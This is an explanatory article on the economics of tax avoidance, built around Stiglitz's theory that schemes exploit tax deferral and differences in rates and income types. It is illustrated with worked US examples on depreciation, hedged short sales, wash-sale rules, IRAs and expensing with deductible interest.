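# The economic theory of where tax avoidance opportunities come from

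## What is tax avoidance, and what is an income tax trying to measure?

Tax avoidance means reducing one's tax by means that are at least arguably legal, whereas tax evasion means reducing it by concealing facts. A landlord who leaves cash rents off her return evades tax, while one who delays selling a building until the gain qualifies for a lower rate, and reports the sale in full, avoids it. Economists came to the subject largely through tax shelters, investments whose return comes in good part from tax savings on the investor's other income. By the early 1980s, shelters were sold on a mass scale in the United States. According to *Background on Tax Shelters* (1983), a briefing that the staff of Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation wrote for a Senate hearing, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was examining 284,828 returns with shelter issues in September 1982, some 36,000 more than a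 year earlier.

In practice, the line between avoidance and evasion is blurry. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), the US Supreme Court affirmed the right to reduce one's taxes by lawful means but ruled against the taxpayer, Evelyn Gregory. She had set up a company and dissolved it six days later to receive a dividend as a capital gain. She had hidden nothing, but the company had no business purpose. The Joint Committee's staff found that some tax shelters of 1983 used incentives Congress had deliberately written, others used devices Congress never intended, and others inflated deductions beyond what the law allowed.

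Economists who study tax avoidance mostly set legality aside and ask why a tax system would tax two routes to the same economic result differently. In *The General Theory of Tax Avoidance* (1986), the best-known statement of their theory, Joseph Stiglitz argued that most common schemes reuse a small set of principles. Judging that claim requires a standard for what counts as "the same economic result", and for an income tax that standard is a definition of income.

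### Economic income

Public-finance economists usually start from a definition that carries the names of two Americans, Robert Haig and Henry Simons. A person's income over a year is what she consumed plus the change in her wealth:

Y = C + (W₁ − W₀)

Here C is consumption, W₀ is wealth at the start of the year and W₁ is wealth at the end. The form of the income makes no difference. Someone whose shares rose by $30,000 and someone who received $30,000 in interest had the same income, even if the first sold no shares, because each could have spent $30,000 without ending the year poorer. Strictly, the wealth terms should be in constant purchasing power, since a gain that only keeps up with prices doesn't make anyone richer. US law taxes the whole dollar gain, and Stiglitz regards the failure to adjust the tax system for inflation as the main distortion that inflation causes.

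Economic income is a benchmark, and departures from it are not necessarily mistakes. Stiglitz warns that the word "avoidance" wrongly suggests that people pay less than they should. He thinks lifetime income is a fairer tax base than annual income. When tax rates rise with income, a person with erratic earnings pays more tax over a lifetime than a steady earner with the same total income. Shifting income from good years to bad ones partly corrects this.

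### One building under US law

Suppose an investor buys a building for $1,000,000 and rents it out. In the first year, she collects $50,000 in rent after running costs, and the building's market value rises by $30,000. She spends $20,000 of the rent and saves the other $30,000. Her consumption is $20,000 and her wealth has grown by $60,000, so her economic income is $80,000. If she had spent all the rent, her economic income would still have been $80,000.

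The tax on this depends on her marginal rate, the rate on the next dollar of income. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (2025) lists seven federal rates for 2026, from 10 to 37 percent, and each applies only to the slice of income between two thresholds. A single person with taxable income of $150,000 owes $28,598, about 19 percent of the total. But her decisions depend on her marginal rate of 24 percent, because one more dollar of income would add 24 cents to her tax and one more dollar of deductions would save her 24 cents. NerdWallet's *IRS Announces 2027 Income Tax Brackets, Updated Standard Deduction* shows that the thresholds adjust for inflation in 2027 while the rates stay the same.

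Suppose the building's owner is single and has income above $640,600, where the 37 percent rate begins in 2026. A tax on her economic income would take 37 percent of $80,000, or $29,600, in the first year. Under actual law she owes $7,400 on the building, and two rules account for the difference.

One is realization. A gain counts for tax only when the owner sells or otherwise disposes of the asset, so the $30,000 rise in value drops out of this year's return. The other is depreciation by schedule. Because buildings and machines are assumed to wear out, the law lets owners of business property deduct its cost over a set number of years, even if its market value rises. If the schedule gives her $30,000 a year, she deducts that amount although the building has become more valuable, and reports $50,000 − $30,000 = $20,000. Some schedules are much faster. For 2025, Congress let a business deduct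 up to $2.5 million of qualifying equipment in the year it put the equipment to use, however long the equipment would last.

If she had borrowed $600,000 of the price at 5 percent, she would pay $30,000 a year in interest. Interest is a real cost, so her economic income would fall to $50,000. Yet she would report a $10,000 tax loss on the building. A 1986 rule on "passive" losses generally keeps investors like her from deducting such a loss from a salary, though they can carry it forward. The loan would also let her deduct interest now, at 37 percent, while the gain is taxed years later at a different rate.

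That other rate matters when she sells. Ignoring the loan, suppose she sells after ten years for $1,300,000. Her gain is the sale price minus her basis, which is generally what the asset cost, according to the IRS's *Topic no. 409, Capital gains and losses*. Each depreciation deduction reduces the basis, and ten years of deductions have brought hers down to $700,000, so her gain is $600,000. The gain is long-term because she held the building for more than a year. For a single person in 2026, the rate on long-term gains is zero up to $49,450 of taxable income, 15 percent up to $545,500 and 20 percent above that. However, the top rate is 25 percent on the part of a building's gain that reverses earlier depreciation. She therefore pays 25 percent on $300,000 and 20 percent on the other $300,000, for a total of $135,000.

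She also pays it later. The present value of a future sum is the amount that would grow to that sum by the due date if put aside today at interest. At 5 percent a year, $135,000 due in ten years has a present value of about $83,000.

If she never sells, the gain may never be subject to income tax. When an owner dies, US law resets the heir's basis to the market value on that date, a rule known as step-up at death. Her heir could sell for $1,300,000 the next day and report no gain. The separate estate tax exempts the first $15 million for deaths in 2026 (IRS, 2025).

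Over the ten years, without the loan, the three treatments compare as follows.

| Federal income tax over ten years | Tax on economic income | Actual law, sale in year ten | Actual law, owner dies in year ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| On $500,000 of rent | $185,000 | $185,000 | $185,000 |
| Saved by depreciation deductions | none | −$111,000 | −$111,000 |
| On the gain | $111,000 | $135,000 | none |
| Total | $296,000 | $209,000 | $74,000 |

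The totals use 2026 tax rates for the whole decade and leave out inflation, state taxes and the 3.8 percent federal tax on high earners' investment income, which would generally apply to both the rent and the gain. They also count a dollar paid in year ten as equal to a dollar paid in year one, which understates her advantage.

Some departures from economic income work against the taxpayer. If her capital losses exceed her capital gains, she can deduct only $3,000 of the excess from other income each year and must carry the rest forward. Congress caps the deduction because gains and losses are generally taxed only on sale, and owners choose when to sell. Without the cap, they could sell whatever had fallen, deduct the losses at once and keep whatever had risen. Taxing every gain and loss as it arose, which economists call accrual taxation, would remove this control over timing, but it would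 require valuing every building in the country every year.

### Short sales and hedges

The building's owner cut her tax while bearing the ordinary risks of owning a building. Much of the theory concerns people who cut their tax without bearing any risk, and to do that they need short sales. A short seller borrows a share, sells it at today's price, and promises to buy a share later and return it. Unlike an owner, she gains when the price falls and loses when it rises. If she sells at $100 and the price drops to $70, she buys the replacement for $70 and makes $30. If the price climbs to $130, she loses $30.

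A person who makes both bets at once has a hedge, a pair of positions in which the gain on one cancels the loss on the other. Suppose an investor bought a share for $20 and it is now worth $100. She wants to get rid of the risk, but selling would trigger tax on her $80 gain. So she keeps her share and sells a borrowed one short for $100. If the price rises to $130, the share she owns and the share she owes are both worth $130. If it falls to $70, both are worth $70. Either way she is left with the $100 in cash. In economic terms she has sold her share, but the tax rules in force when Stiglitz wrote did not treat this as a sale. If she kept both positions until she died, her heirs could return the borrowed share out of the estate and, because of step-up, nobody would ever pay income tax on the $80.

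In 1997 Congress began to treat a short sale of a share the investor already holds as a sale of that share. Stiglitz's version can instead use any security, or mixture of securities, whose price moves exactly with the share's. In the idealised markets of his model, one always exists.

### Paper shelters and oil wells

A hedge can also produce tax losses without an economic loss. Suppose an investor buys $100,000 of one security and sells short $100,000 of another that moves with it. If prices move by 10 percent, one position gains $10,000 and the other loses $10,000, so her wealth is unchanged. She closes the losing position, reports the loss, and opens a replacement to maintain the hedge. If she has $10,000 of long-term gains elsewhere, taxed at 20 percent, the loss saves her $2,000 this year. She can leave the gain on the hedge unrealized for as long as she likes. In principle, the strategy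 requires no money of her own and no productive activity.

An oil-drilling shelter also yields early deductions, since the law lets investors write off many drilling costs at once instead of over the life of the well. An investor in the 37 percent tax bracket who puts $100,000 into a well and deducts $70,000 in the first year cuts that year's tax by $25,900. But the money pays for actual drilling, the well may turn out dry, and Congress wrote the deduction to get wells drilled.

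Stiglitz took his terms for this contrast from Cordes and Galper's *Tax shelter activity* (1985). Hedged trades are "pure tax shelters", or pure arbitrage, in which the taxpayer holds offsetting positions that together carry no economic risk but lower the tax bill. Drilling is a "tax-preferred activity". All four schemes that Stiglitz works through are pure tax shelters.

A pure arbitrage shelter moves money from the Treasury to the taxpayer and, apart from fees, uses up little else. A tax subsidy for drilling draws in labour and capital that would have gone elsewhere, and the investor may not keep the benefit, because competition from others who want the deduction changes what a share in a well costs and earns. Stiglitz considers these price effects crucial for judging who gains from real estate and oil shelters, but his paper leaves them out. The rented building falls somewhere between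 the two. It houses tenants and its owner bears the risk of a bad market, but the timing of its deductions and its interest payments can produce losses on paper in years when she grows richer.

### Many tricks or a few flaws

The Joint Committee's briefing describes six tax acts between 1969 and 1982 that contained provisions against shelters, including separate rules for farmers, film producers, equipment lessors and the owners of sports franchises. Investors still put about $9 billion into marketed shelters in 1982, up from $8 billion the year before. With a separate rule for each industry, shelters can look like an endless supply of unrelated tricks. The law professor Calvin Johnson (1995) argued that the 1986 reform set out to abolish tax shelters without anybody having defined one, and that its main remedy, the rule on passive losses, does not help to tell a real loss from an artificial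 one.

Stiglitz's rival view is that, even as the rules change, tax avoidance exploits only three things: a tax paid later costs less, different people face different tax rates, and so do different kinds of income. If he is right, the building, the hedged share and many schemes not yet invented all rely on these same features of the income tax. He acknowledged that his claim covers only "most of at least the common" schemes and applies to the individual income tax, not the corporate one. He also reached it by reasoning from a model. "I am not an empirical economist," he told his audience, and he did not count how many of the shelters then on sale fitted his principles.

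## What are the basic sources of avoidance in Stiglitz's theory?

Stiglitz's theory grew out of his study of the American tax on capital gains. In *Some Aspects of the Taxation of Capital Gains* (1983), he asked how a rational investor would respond to this tax if she could borrow and sell short as much as she liked. He concluded that she could avoid all income tax, including the tax on her wages, in at least four ways. In *The General Theory of Tax Avoidance*, which began as a 1985 talk to the National Tax Association, he traced these four methods and many other schemes back to three principles.

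### The three principles

One principle is postponement: because gains count only on realization, people can choose when to pay.

Another source is arbitrage between tax rates. A family can move income from a member with a high marginal rate to one with a low rate, and a single person can move it from a year when her rate is high to a year when it is low. Both work because marginal rates rise with income. Stiglitz calculated that a wealthy couple with four children could have saved at most $90,700 in 1983 by setting up eight trusts, but only if their income was at least $745,400. Parents often gave such a trust a different tax year from the child's, which also postponed the tax by almost a year.

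The last principle is arbitrage between types of income, which means earning income in a lightly taxed form while deducting costs from heavily taxed income. Stiglitz attributes these opportunities to attempts to encourage particular activities, such as risky ventures and saving for retirement. He uses "arbitrage" loosely, since the word normally refers to a trade without risk and many of these transfers involve no hedge.

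An Individual Retirement Account (IRA) can draw on all three sources. It lets a saver deduct what she pays in, leaves the interest untaxed while it accumulates, and taxes whatever she withdraws. Suppose a woman with a marginal tax rate of 50 percent earns an extra $1,000 and the interest rate is 10 percent. Outside an IRA, she pays $500 in tax and saves the other $500. She also pays half the interest in tax each year, so her savings grow at 5 percent and reach $814 after ten years. If she puts the whole $1,000 into an IRA, it grows to $2,594. She pays half of that in tax when she withdraws it and keeps $1,297. Because $500 would have grown to the same amount at the full 10 percent, postponing the tax on her wage has in effect made her interest tax-free.

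If her marginal rate has fallen to 30 percent by the time she retires, she keeps $1,816. The extra $519 comes from the difference between her own marginal rates at the two dates.

Now suppose she had meant to spend the $500 instead of saving it. She can still put the $1,000 into the IRA and borrow $500 to spend. Because the interest is deductible, the loan costs her 5 percent a year after tax, and she owes $814 after ten years. Even if her tax rate is still 50 percent, she receives $1,297 from the account. She has spent as much as she would have without the IRA and has about $480 left over, because she deducted the interest she paid and owed no tax on the interest she earned. Stiglitz points out that forbidding people to borrow for their IRA contributions would not stop this, since they can contribute their wages and borrow for something else.

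Stiglitz adds that, in a perfect capital market, the real tax saving from an IRA comes from the gap between deductible and untaxed interest, not from postponing tax. The three principles therefore overlap. Which principle explains a given tax saving depends partly on what the saver would otherwise have done, so it is harder to count how many shelters rely on each.

### Hedged postponement

Unlike an IRA, the four methods in the 1983 paper have no contribution limit. The paper assumes a perfect capital market, in which everyone can borrow and lend at one safe interest rate, short sellers receive the full sale price at once, and trading costs nothing. It also assumes that heirs owe no income tax on gains that accrued before the death, that people can deduct capital losses from wages without limit, and that investors may sell a security at a loss and buy it back immediately.

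The investor in the previous section who hedged her $20 share instead of selling it used the simplest form of the first method. Stiglitz then uses the hedge to produce losses that eliminate the tax on a wage.

Suppose a man earns $10,000 a year, and a share that costs $100 is certain to rise or fall by at least $10 over the year. In January he buys 1,000 shares and sells 1,000 short. The short sale pays for the purchase, so he needs no money of his own. By the end of December the price has risen to $110, and his $10,000 gain on the shares he owns offsets a $10,000 loss on the short position. He closes the short position, deducts the loss from his wage and reports no taxable income. At the same time he sells another 1,000 shares short at $110 to stay hedged. He keeps the shares he owns, so his gain on them isn't taxed yet. If the price had fallen to $90, he would have sold the shares he owned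 and kept the short position open.

In the second year he needs new positions, because if the price fell back to $100, the shares he bought at $100 would show no loss and the short sale at $110 would show a gain. So he buys another 1,000 shares at $110 and sells another 1,000 short. If the price then rises to $120, he loses on the short sales, and if it falls to $100, he loses on the newer shares. Either way he has at least $10,000 of losses to set against his wage. He does this every year until he dies, when his heirs close out the positions and, under Stiglitz's assumption, owe no tax on the accumulated gains.

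Constantinides (1983) reached part of this result at about the same time in *Capital Market Equilibrium with Personal Tax*. He showed that owning a share gives the investor an option to realize losses immediately and defer gains, and that this option accounts for a large fraction of the benefit of holding the share. Unlike Stiglitz's investor, who creates whatever losses he needs, Constantinides's shareholder waits for losses to occur.

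The assumption about death does not always hold. Describing a paper by Rohit Chaudhary of Tulan Capital, Swedroe explains in *Retire the Shorts, Keep the Longs* that step-up applies to the shares an investor owns but not to his short positions. The estate has to buy back the borrowed shares and pay tax on any gain, usually at short-term rates. In the example, the first year's gain would escape tax because the price rose, so the gain was on the shares he owned. If the price had fallen, the gain would have been on the short position, and his estate would owe tax on it. Stiglitz did consider a law that taxed all gains at death, and noted that postponing gains until then would still be the best policy.

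### Short-term losses against long-term gains

Investors can also reduce their tax without waiting for death, by taking losses as short-term and gains as long-term. To qualify for the lower long-term rate, an investor had to hold an asset for a minimum period, which was a year in the 1983 model and six months in the examples of the 1985 talk. Stiglitz again has the investor buy one security and sell short another whose price moves exactly with it. Just before the minimum period ends, she closes whichever side has lost money and deducts a short-term loss. A moment later, when the other side qualifies for the lower rate, she realizes the gain. She takes out another hedge to cover the time between the two transactions.

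Suppose her marginal rate is 50 percent, long-term gains bear 40 percent of that rate, or 20 percent, and each side has moved by $10,000. The short-term loss saves her $5,000. The long-term gain costs her $2,000. She has made no money on the trades and has cut her tax by $3,000. For any marginal rate τ, and any difference Δp between the price at the start and at the end, the saving is

0.6 × τ × |Δp|

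The 0.6 is the share of the gain that escapes tax. The vertical bars mean that only the size of the price change counts, so she saves the same amount whether the market rises or falls.

This method reverses the common advice to hold on to winning shares to avoid the tax. Even an investor with no hedge can gain from selling winners early. Suppose she paid $100 for a share, it is worth $150 just after the minimum period ends, and she sells it and immediately buys it back. She pays $10 in tax. If the price soon returns to $100, she can sell again, claim a short-term loss of $50 and save $25. If she had kept the original share, she would have had no loss to claim. If the price rises instead, she has only paid the $10 early, because her higher basis will cut her eventual tax by the same amount. Stiglitz compares her position to holding a put option, the right to sell something at a fixed price,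 which gains value as the market falls. She pays for it with the extra $10 of tax she owes now because she sold.

### Borrowing against appreciating assets

Interest and capital gains are both returns on capital, but the tax rules treat them differently. Stiglitz uses gold as his example. If the future price of gold were certain, it should rise at the rate of interest, and the owner would receive her whole return as a capital gain.

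Suppose the interest rate is 10 percent and a woman earning $10,000 a year borrows $100,000 to buy gold. After a year, she owes $10,000 of interest and her gold is worth $110,000. She borrows another $10,000 against the gold to pay the interest and deducts that interest from her wage, which leaves no taxable income. She doesn't sell the gold, so its $10,000 gain isn't taxed. She now owns $110,000 of gold and owes $110,000, so her wealth is unchanged. When she dies, her heirs sell the gold to repay the loan and pay no tax on the gain. The lender takes no risk, because the gold always covers the debt.

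If the law taxes long-term gains at a lower rate, she can also sell the gold as soon as it qualifies for that rate and borrow a little more to create deductions that cover this tax as well. She therefore doesn't have to hold the gold until she dies.

Real gold is a risky asset, but the method requires only an options market and an asset that is sure to gain something. The investor buys the asset and sells the right to whatever it earns above the guaranteed minimum. She keeps a fixed return as a capital gain and bears no risk.

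### Year-end rollovers

Because income is taxed one year at a time, an investor can use a hedge to defer tax even if long-term and short-term gains are taxed at the same rate. In a rollover, the investor closes the losing side of the hedge on December 31 and the winning side on January 1, so the loss reduces this year's income and the gain falls into the next tax year.

The drawback is that the postponed tax comes due again each year. The man with the $10,000 wage needs $10,000 of losses in the first year and $20,000 in the second, to cover another wage and the gain he realized in January. By the fortieth year he needs $400,000. If the price moves by $10, he must hold 40,000 shares and owe another 40,000, or about $4 million on each side if the price is still near $100. Under the long-term rule, only 40 percent of each gain is taxed, so he needs $14,000 of losses in the second year, $15,600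 in the third, and never more than $16,667. The four methods are therefore not interchangeable once trading costs money.

In 1981, Congress tried to stop year-end rollovers by treating certain contracts as if their owners had sold them on December 31. Stiglitz observed that this did nothing about the switch from short-term losses to long-term gains, which doesn't depend on the calendar year.

The table lists what each method requires beyond a perfect capital market, according to the propositions in the 1983 paper.

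| Method | Price behaviour | Tax rules |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged postponement | A price certain to move by some minimum amount each year | No income tax on gains at death, unlimited deduction of capital losses, no ban on repurchase |
| Short-term losses against long-term gains | Same | Same, plus a lower rate on long-term gains than on short-term gains |
| Borrowing against appreciating assets | A certain gain, or a certain minimum gain and an options market | No income tax on gains at death, unlimited deduction of capital losses, no ban on repurchase, unlimited deduction of interest |
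| Year-end rollover | A price certain to move by some minimum amount each year | No income tax on gains at death, unlimited deduction of capital losses, no ban on repurchase |

Stiglitz deliberately gave his investor a fixed marginal rate, so the four methods use postponement and the differences between types of income. None of them relies on different people paying different rates.

### Why a rational investor would pay nothing

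Each of the four methods is a proof of the same theorem, that in a perfect capital market a rational investor can pay no tax and still consume and bequeath exactly what she would in a world without taxes, in every year and however events turn out.

The argument for hedged postponement goes as follows. Let y be the investor's wage this year, p the price of a share, A the number of shares she holds and B her debt, with A₀ and B₀ for last year's holdings and debt, r for the interest rate and T for her tax. Her consumption is

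C = y + (B − B₀) − rB₀ − p(A − A₀) − T

She can spend her wage plus any new borrowing, minus the interest on her old debt, the cost of any shares she adds, and her tax. Whatever plan she would have followed without taxes fixes A and B for every year and every course of events.

She now buys n more shares and sells n shares short. The short sale pays for the purchase, and from then on one position gains exactly what the other loses. Whatever happens to the price, every term in the equation except T is the same as before.

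Let θ be the smallest amount by which the price can move in a year. With n shares on each side of the hedge, one side loses at least nθ. If she realizes this loss, her taxable income is at most y − nθ. Choosing n = y/θ brings it to zero, so her tax T is zero and she consumes as much as she would without taxes. In the example, y was $10,000 and θ was $10, so she needed 1,000 shares on each side. If θ were $1, she would need 10,000.

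Each year she restores the hedge, making it large enough to cover her new wage and any gains from share sales her plan requires. When she dies, the tax on her remaining unrealized gains is cancelled.

Stiglitz notes that the trades work whether or not she chose her investments wisely, because they preserve whatever she would have done.

The weakest step in the proof is the assumption that the share price is certain to move, because a real share can end the year at the price where it started. Stiglitz relaxes this assumption in a footnote, requiring only that the price be θ away from its starting point at some moment during the year. A volatile share will very likely meet this condition, and a larger hedge reduces the chance of failure without eliminating it.

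If the theorem described real taxpayers, the tax would lead them to make meaningless financial trades and would otherwise change nothing. Auerbach (1992), in *On the Design and Reform of Capital Gains Taxation*, accepted that such trades would leave investors' underlying decisions largely unchanged, but pointed out that the government might have to replace the lost revenue with other taxes that do distort decisions. But the US government collects a great deal of tax on capital income, and Stiglitz took this as evidence that markets are imperfect, that taxpayers are less astute than his model assumes, or both.

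### The ban on repurchasing the same security

Tax lawyers can reply that the law already forbids the key step. Under the U.S. Code's *Loss from wash sales of stock or securities*, an investor who sells a security at a loss can't deduct the loss if she buys "substantially identical" stock or securities within 30 days before or after the sale. According to KPMG (2022), US tax rules already blocked such losses in 1921, because an investor who sells and immediately buys back has not changed her economic position.

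Stiglitz argues that no security is unique in a perfect capital market, because many other securities, or mixtures of them, provide the pattern of returns an investor wants. In the 1983 paper he adds a fourth market condition, that at least two assets or portfolios have perfectly correlated returns, and proves that the wash-sale rule then never binds. Suppose shares in companies A and B always move together. Instead of buying A and selling A short, the investor buys A and sells B short. If their prices rise, she closes the short position in B at a loss and then sells A at a long-term gain. The next year she buys B and sells A short.

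Stiglitz relies on diversification to argue that such pairs plausibly exist. Economists often argued that as few as 25 randomly chosen securities would move almost exactly with the market as a whole. If that is right, two such portfolios with no company in common could replace each other in a hedge. The match isn't exact, so the ban leaves real investors with some risk that investors in the model don't face.

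Extending the rule to close substitutes would create a problem of proof, because whether two securities are substitutes depends on the investor's beliefs about their future returns, which a court can't observe. Even if a court could infer those beliefs from past prices, Stiglitz thought the exercise would be a nightmare for the courts. The 1997 rule on short sales has the same limit, since the U.S. Code's *Sec. 1259* applies it to "the same or substantially identical property", which leaves room for a share that is merely similar.

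Wealthy Americans now use this room for avoidance on a large scale. TaxProf Blog's *Stock Gains Without All the Taxes* (2026) reports that investors hold $1.1 trillion in direct indexing. They own an index's shares individually, sell those that fall, and buy similar ones. Another $150 billion or more is in a newer version that adds short sales. In an example from Mint's *American investors' trick to lower taxes*, a client puts in $100, and the manager uses short sales and borrowed money to hold $130 of shares and owe $30 of others. The manager then replaces the positions that lose money with similar securities.

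These strategies support Stiglitz's claim that the wash-sale rule doesn't stop people who can find substitutes. They don't test the zero-tax theorem, because the client still has $100 exposed to the market, the two sides of her position only roughly offset each other, and she usually has to realize her gains eventually too.

### Limits on losses and the netting of gains

Two other rules appear to block the four methods. One limits the capital losses an investor can deduct from wages to $3,000 a year. The other requires her to set long-term gains against short-term losses before calculating her tax. In the $10,000 example, this netting would cancel the whole benefit because the loss and the gain add up to zero, so she would neither deduct the loss at 50 percent nor pay tax on the gain at 20 percent.

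Stiglitz answers both objections with the same riskless options trade, which produces both deductible interest and a short-term capital gain. Suppose a share costs $100 and the interest rate is 5 percent. The investor buys the share, buys the right to sell it for $105 in a year, and sells someone else the right to buy it from her for $105 at that time. If the share ends the year above $105, the other person buys it at that price. If it ends below, she uses her right to sell. She receives $105 in every case, and in a perfect market the package costs $100, so she is in effect lending at 5 percent, but her $5 return is a capital gain rather than interest.

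Suppose she borrows $200,000 at 5 percent and buys 2,000 of these packages. She pays $10,000 of interest, which she deducts from her wage, and earns a $10,000 short-term capital gain, so she breaks even before tax. The short-term gain offsets her $10,000 short-term loss, leaving only her long-term gain to be taxed. The interest deduction saves her $5,000 in tax and the long-term gain adds $2,000, so she is again $3,000 better off.

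The 1983 paper describes other trades with the same purpose. An investor can sell a share short just before it pays a dividend of, say, $5. She has to pay the share's lender $5 to replace the dividend, and under the rules of the time she could deduct that payment from ordinary income. The share price then drops by about $5, giving her a capital gain that can offset a capital loss. A rented building like the one in the previous section can serve the same purpose, because it can produce an ordinary loss now and a capital gain later. Congress had restricted several such devices in 1981, and Stiglitz didn't claim that all of them still worked.

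Interest deductions are also limited. Stiglitz concluded that under these limits the options trade could still eliminate the tax on all of an investor's capital income, but only on a limited amount of her wages.

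## Why is paying a tax later worth money?

Several of Stiglitz's methods work by postponing tax, which is worth money because the taxpayer can invest the amount in the meantime. Suppose an investor's shares rise by $25,000 this year and her marginal rate is 40 percent. A tax on economic income would take $10,000 now, but she owes nothing until she sells, so the $10,000 stays in the shares. If they rise another 10 percent next year and she then sells, that $10,000 has earned her $1,000, of which she keeps $600 after tax. The Treasury receives its $10,000 a year late, so it has in effect given her an interest-free loan. She also chooses when to sell and pay the tax, and if the shares fall back to their old price first, she no longer owes any tax on the gain.

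Deferred tax works like a loan from the government, and the loan grows as the asset gains value. Suppose an investor puts $100 into shares that rise by 10 percent a year for twenty years. If she paid 40 percent tax on each year's gain out of the investment, it would grow at 6 percent a year and reach $321. If she pays tax only when she sells at the end, the shares reach $673, the tax is $229 and she keeps $444. This is the same as earning 7.7 percent a year after tax, so deferral cuts her effective tax rate from 40 percent to about 23 percent.

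### Deducting an investment at once

An early deduction creates the same kind of loan. In 1948, the economist E. Cary Brown showed that if a business can deduct the whole cost of an investment immediately, which tax lawyers call expensing, the tax on the investment's profit disappears. Johnson (2022), in *Interest Ceiling Must Be Adjusted Basis Times Interest Rate*, illustrates this with a 40 percent tax rate and a 10 percent return.

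A business owner has earned $100 and wants to buy equipment that will, in one year, bring in 10 percent more than it cost and then be worthless. The table shows what she keeps under three sets of rules.

| | Cost deducted when the money comes back | Cost deducted at once | Cost never deducted, profit exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on the $100 she earned | $40 | none | $40 |
| Amount invested | $60 | $100 | $60 |
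| Receipts after one year | $66 | $110 | $66 |
| Tax on the receipts | $2.40 | $44 | none |
| Amount she keeps | $63.60 | $66 | $66 |

With expensing, she pays tax on the full $110 because she has already used up her basis. She still ends up with $66, exactly as if she had paid tax on her earnings and then invested in something tax-free. If t is the tax rate, r the annual return and n the number of years, exempting the profit leaves her with

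100 × (1 − t) × (1 + r)ⁿ

and expensing leaves her with

100 × (1 + r)ⁿ × (1 − t)

Both formulas use the same three numbers in a different order. *Expensing for Extraordinary Returns* (Johnson, 2007) applies them to an investment that grows 10,000-fold within weeks. At a tax rate of 35 percent, both give $650,000.

By letting her deduct $100 at once, the Treasury in effect lends her $40 for a year without interest. At 10 percent, she saves $4 in interest, which covers the $4 tax on the equipment's $10 profit. The retirement account in the previous section worked the same way over ten years.

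Halperin and Warren (2014), in *Understanding Income Tax Deferral*, call this "pure deferral" and stress that it amounts to exemption only under certain assumptions. Law professor Charlotte Crane lists them in her Jotwell review of the article: the investor must be able to reinvest her tax savings immediately at the same rate of return, her tax rate must stay constant, and she must have enough other income to use the deduction.

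The assumption that tax savings can be reinvested at the same return is doubtful for unusually profitable investments. Suppose the tax rate is 40 percent and an investor owns a patent that can turn $100 into $150 in a year, but can't absorb any more money. With expensing, she invests $60 after tax and receives $90 after tax. She puts the $40 of tax savings into ordinary expensed equipment earning 10 percent, which returns $44 after tax, so she ends up with $134 instead of $150. The $16 difference is 40 percent of the $40 by which her profit exceeded an ordinary $10 return. Expensing therefore exempts the ordinary return and taxes the rest in full.

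Tom Neubig of the accounting firm Ernst & Young argued in 2007 that expensed investments with extraordinary returns therefore bear effective tax rates in the high 20s, in percent. Johnson replied that taxing money before someone invests it normally shrinks the investment, so a fair comparison is between $100 of untaxed money and $60 of taxed money, as in the table. He thought investors who know in advance of a 10,000-fold return are usually being paid for their talent or work, and that the government should tax that pay. He agreed with Neubig that owners can't reinvest the receipts from a patent in more of the same patent.

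### Adding deductible interest

The tax Brown analysed doesn't let firms deduct interest, as Sinn (1989) notes, but actual income taxes usually do. Suppose the owner borrows the whole $100 at 10 percent and buys equipment that brings in $110. She owes the bank $110, so before tax she gains nothing.

She deducts the $100 immediately and saves $40 of tax on her other income. A year later she reports $110 of receipts, deducts $10 of interest and pays 40 percent tax on the remaining $100, which is $40. She has had the use of the Treasury's $40 for a year. If she lends it out at 10 percent, she earns $4, pays $1.60 in tax on it and keeps $2.40. Johnson gets the same figure by assuming she uses the $40 to reduce her loan to $60. She then pays $6 of interest, and deducting it saves her $2.40 in tax.

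The investor ends up with $2.40 more than she would have in a world without taxes, so her tax on the investment is negative. If she could deduct the cost only when the money came back, her $10 gain and $10 of interest would cancel and she would owe nothing. The subsidy arises because expensing has already removed the tax on her profit, and she then deducts the interest she paid to earn it from taxable income.

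A negative tax can make an investment that loses money before tax profitable after tax. If the equipment brings in $108, she loses $2 before tax but gains $1.20 after tax. She breaks even after tax at $106, a 6 percent return on money borrowed at 10 percent. Johnson's main objection to the subsidy is that it draws capital into projects like this one, although Congress never decided that they deserved support.

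Congress dealt with a similar problem in 1917, when it stopped people from deducting interest on money they borrowed to buy tax-exempt bonds. Johnson would extend that principle by limiting a borrower's interest deduction to the interest rate times the basis of her assets. If she immediately deducted $30 of the cost of a $100 machine, she could deduct interest on up to $70 of debt. If she deducted the whole cost, she could deduct no interest.

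The lender's tax can also offset the subsidy. If the bank pays 40 percent tax on the $6 of interest, it pays the Treasury the same $2.40 that the owner saved. The investment as a whole is then untaxed but not subsidized. Stiglitz noted more generally that avoidance through borrowing would achieve nothing if everyone had the same marginal rate. In practice, many lenders pay little tax on interest. Johnson estimated their rate in 2007 from the gap between the yields on Treasury bonds and on tax-exempt municipal bonds, which shows how much yield investors will give up to avoid tax. He put it at 2 to 9 percent, when the top rate for borrowers was 35 percent. He concluded that the Treasury lost between 25 and 33 cents on each dollar of interest that top-rate borrowers paid. The estimate is old, and his two sources of bond yields gave quite different answers.

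### The 2025 tax act

The combination of expensing and debt became more generous in July 2025, when Congress passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act. The law permanently restored the immediate deduction of the full cost of most business equipment, with no dollar limit, and extended it to some factory buildings.

The act also relaxed the limit on interest deductions. Larger businesses can generally deduct interest only up to 30 percent of an adjusted measure of their income and must carry the rest forward. From 2022 to 2024, Congress measured that income after depreciation, so a company that expensed more equipment could deduct less interest. The 2025 act went back to measuring it before depreciation. A company that earns $1,000,000 before interest and depreciation, and expenses $800,000 of machines, could deduct $60,000 of interest under the old measure and can deduct $300,000 under the new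 one. Johnson had criticised the earlier version of this measure because it comes from the tests banks use to judge whether a borrower can make her payments. It doesn't depend on whether she has already deducted the cost of what she bought.

Economists summarise the effect of such rules with the marginal effective tax rate. The Congressional Research Service defines it as the share of an investment's return that goes in taxes over the investment's life, in present value. It is the return before tax minus the return after tax, divided by the return before tax. Suppose a company borrows at 10 percent from a lender who pays no tax, deducts the interest, and immediately deducts the full cost of what it buys. At the corporate rate of 21 percent, the investment breaks even if it returns 7.9 percent before tax. The return after tax is the 10 percent the lender receives, so the effective rate is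 (7.9 − 10) ÷ 7.9, or about −27 percent. For an unincorporated business whose owner pays 37 percent, the break-even return is 6.3 percent and the effective rate is about −59 percent.

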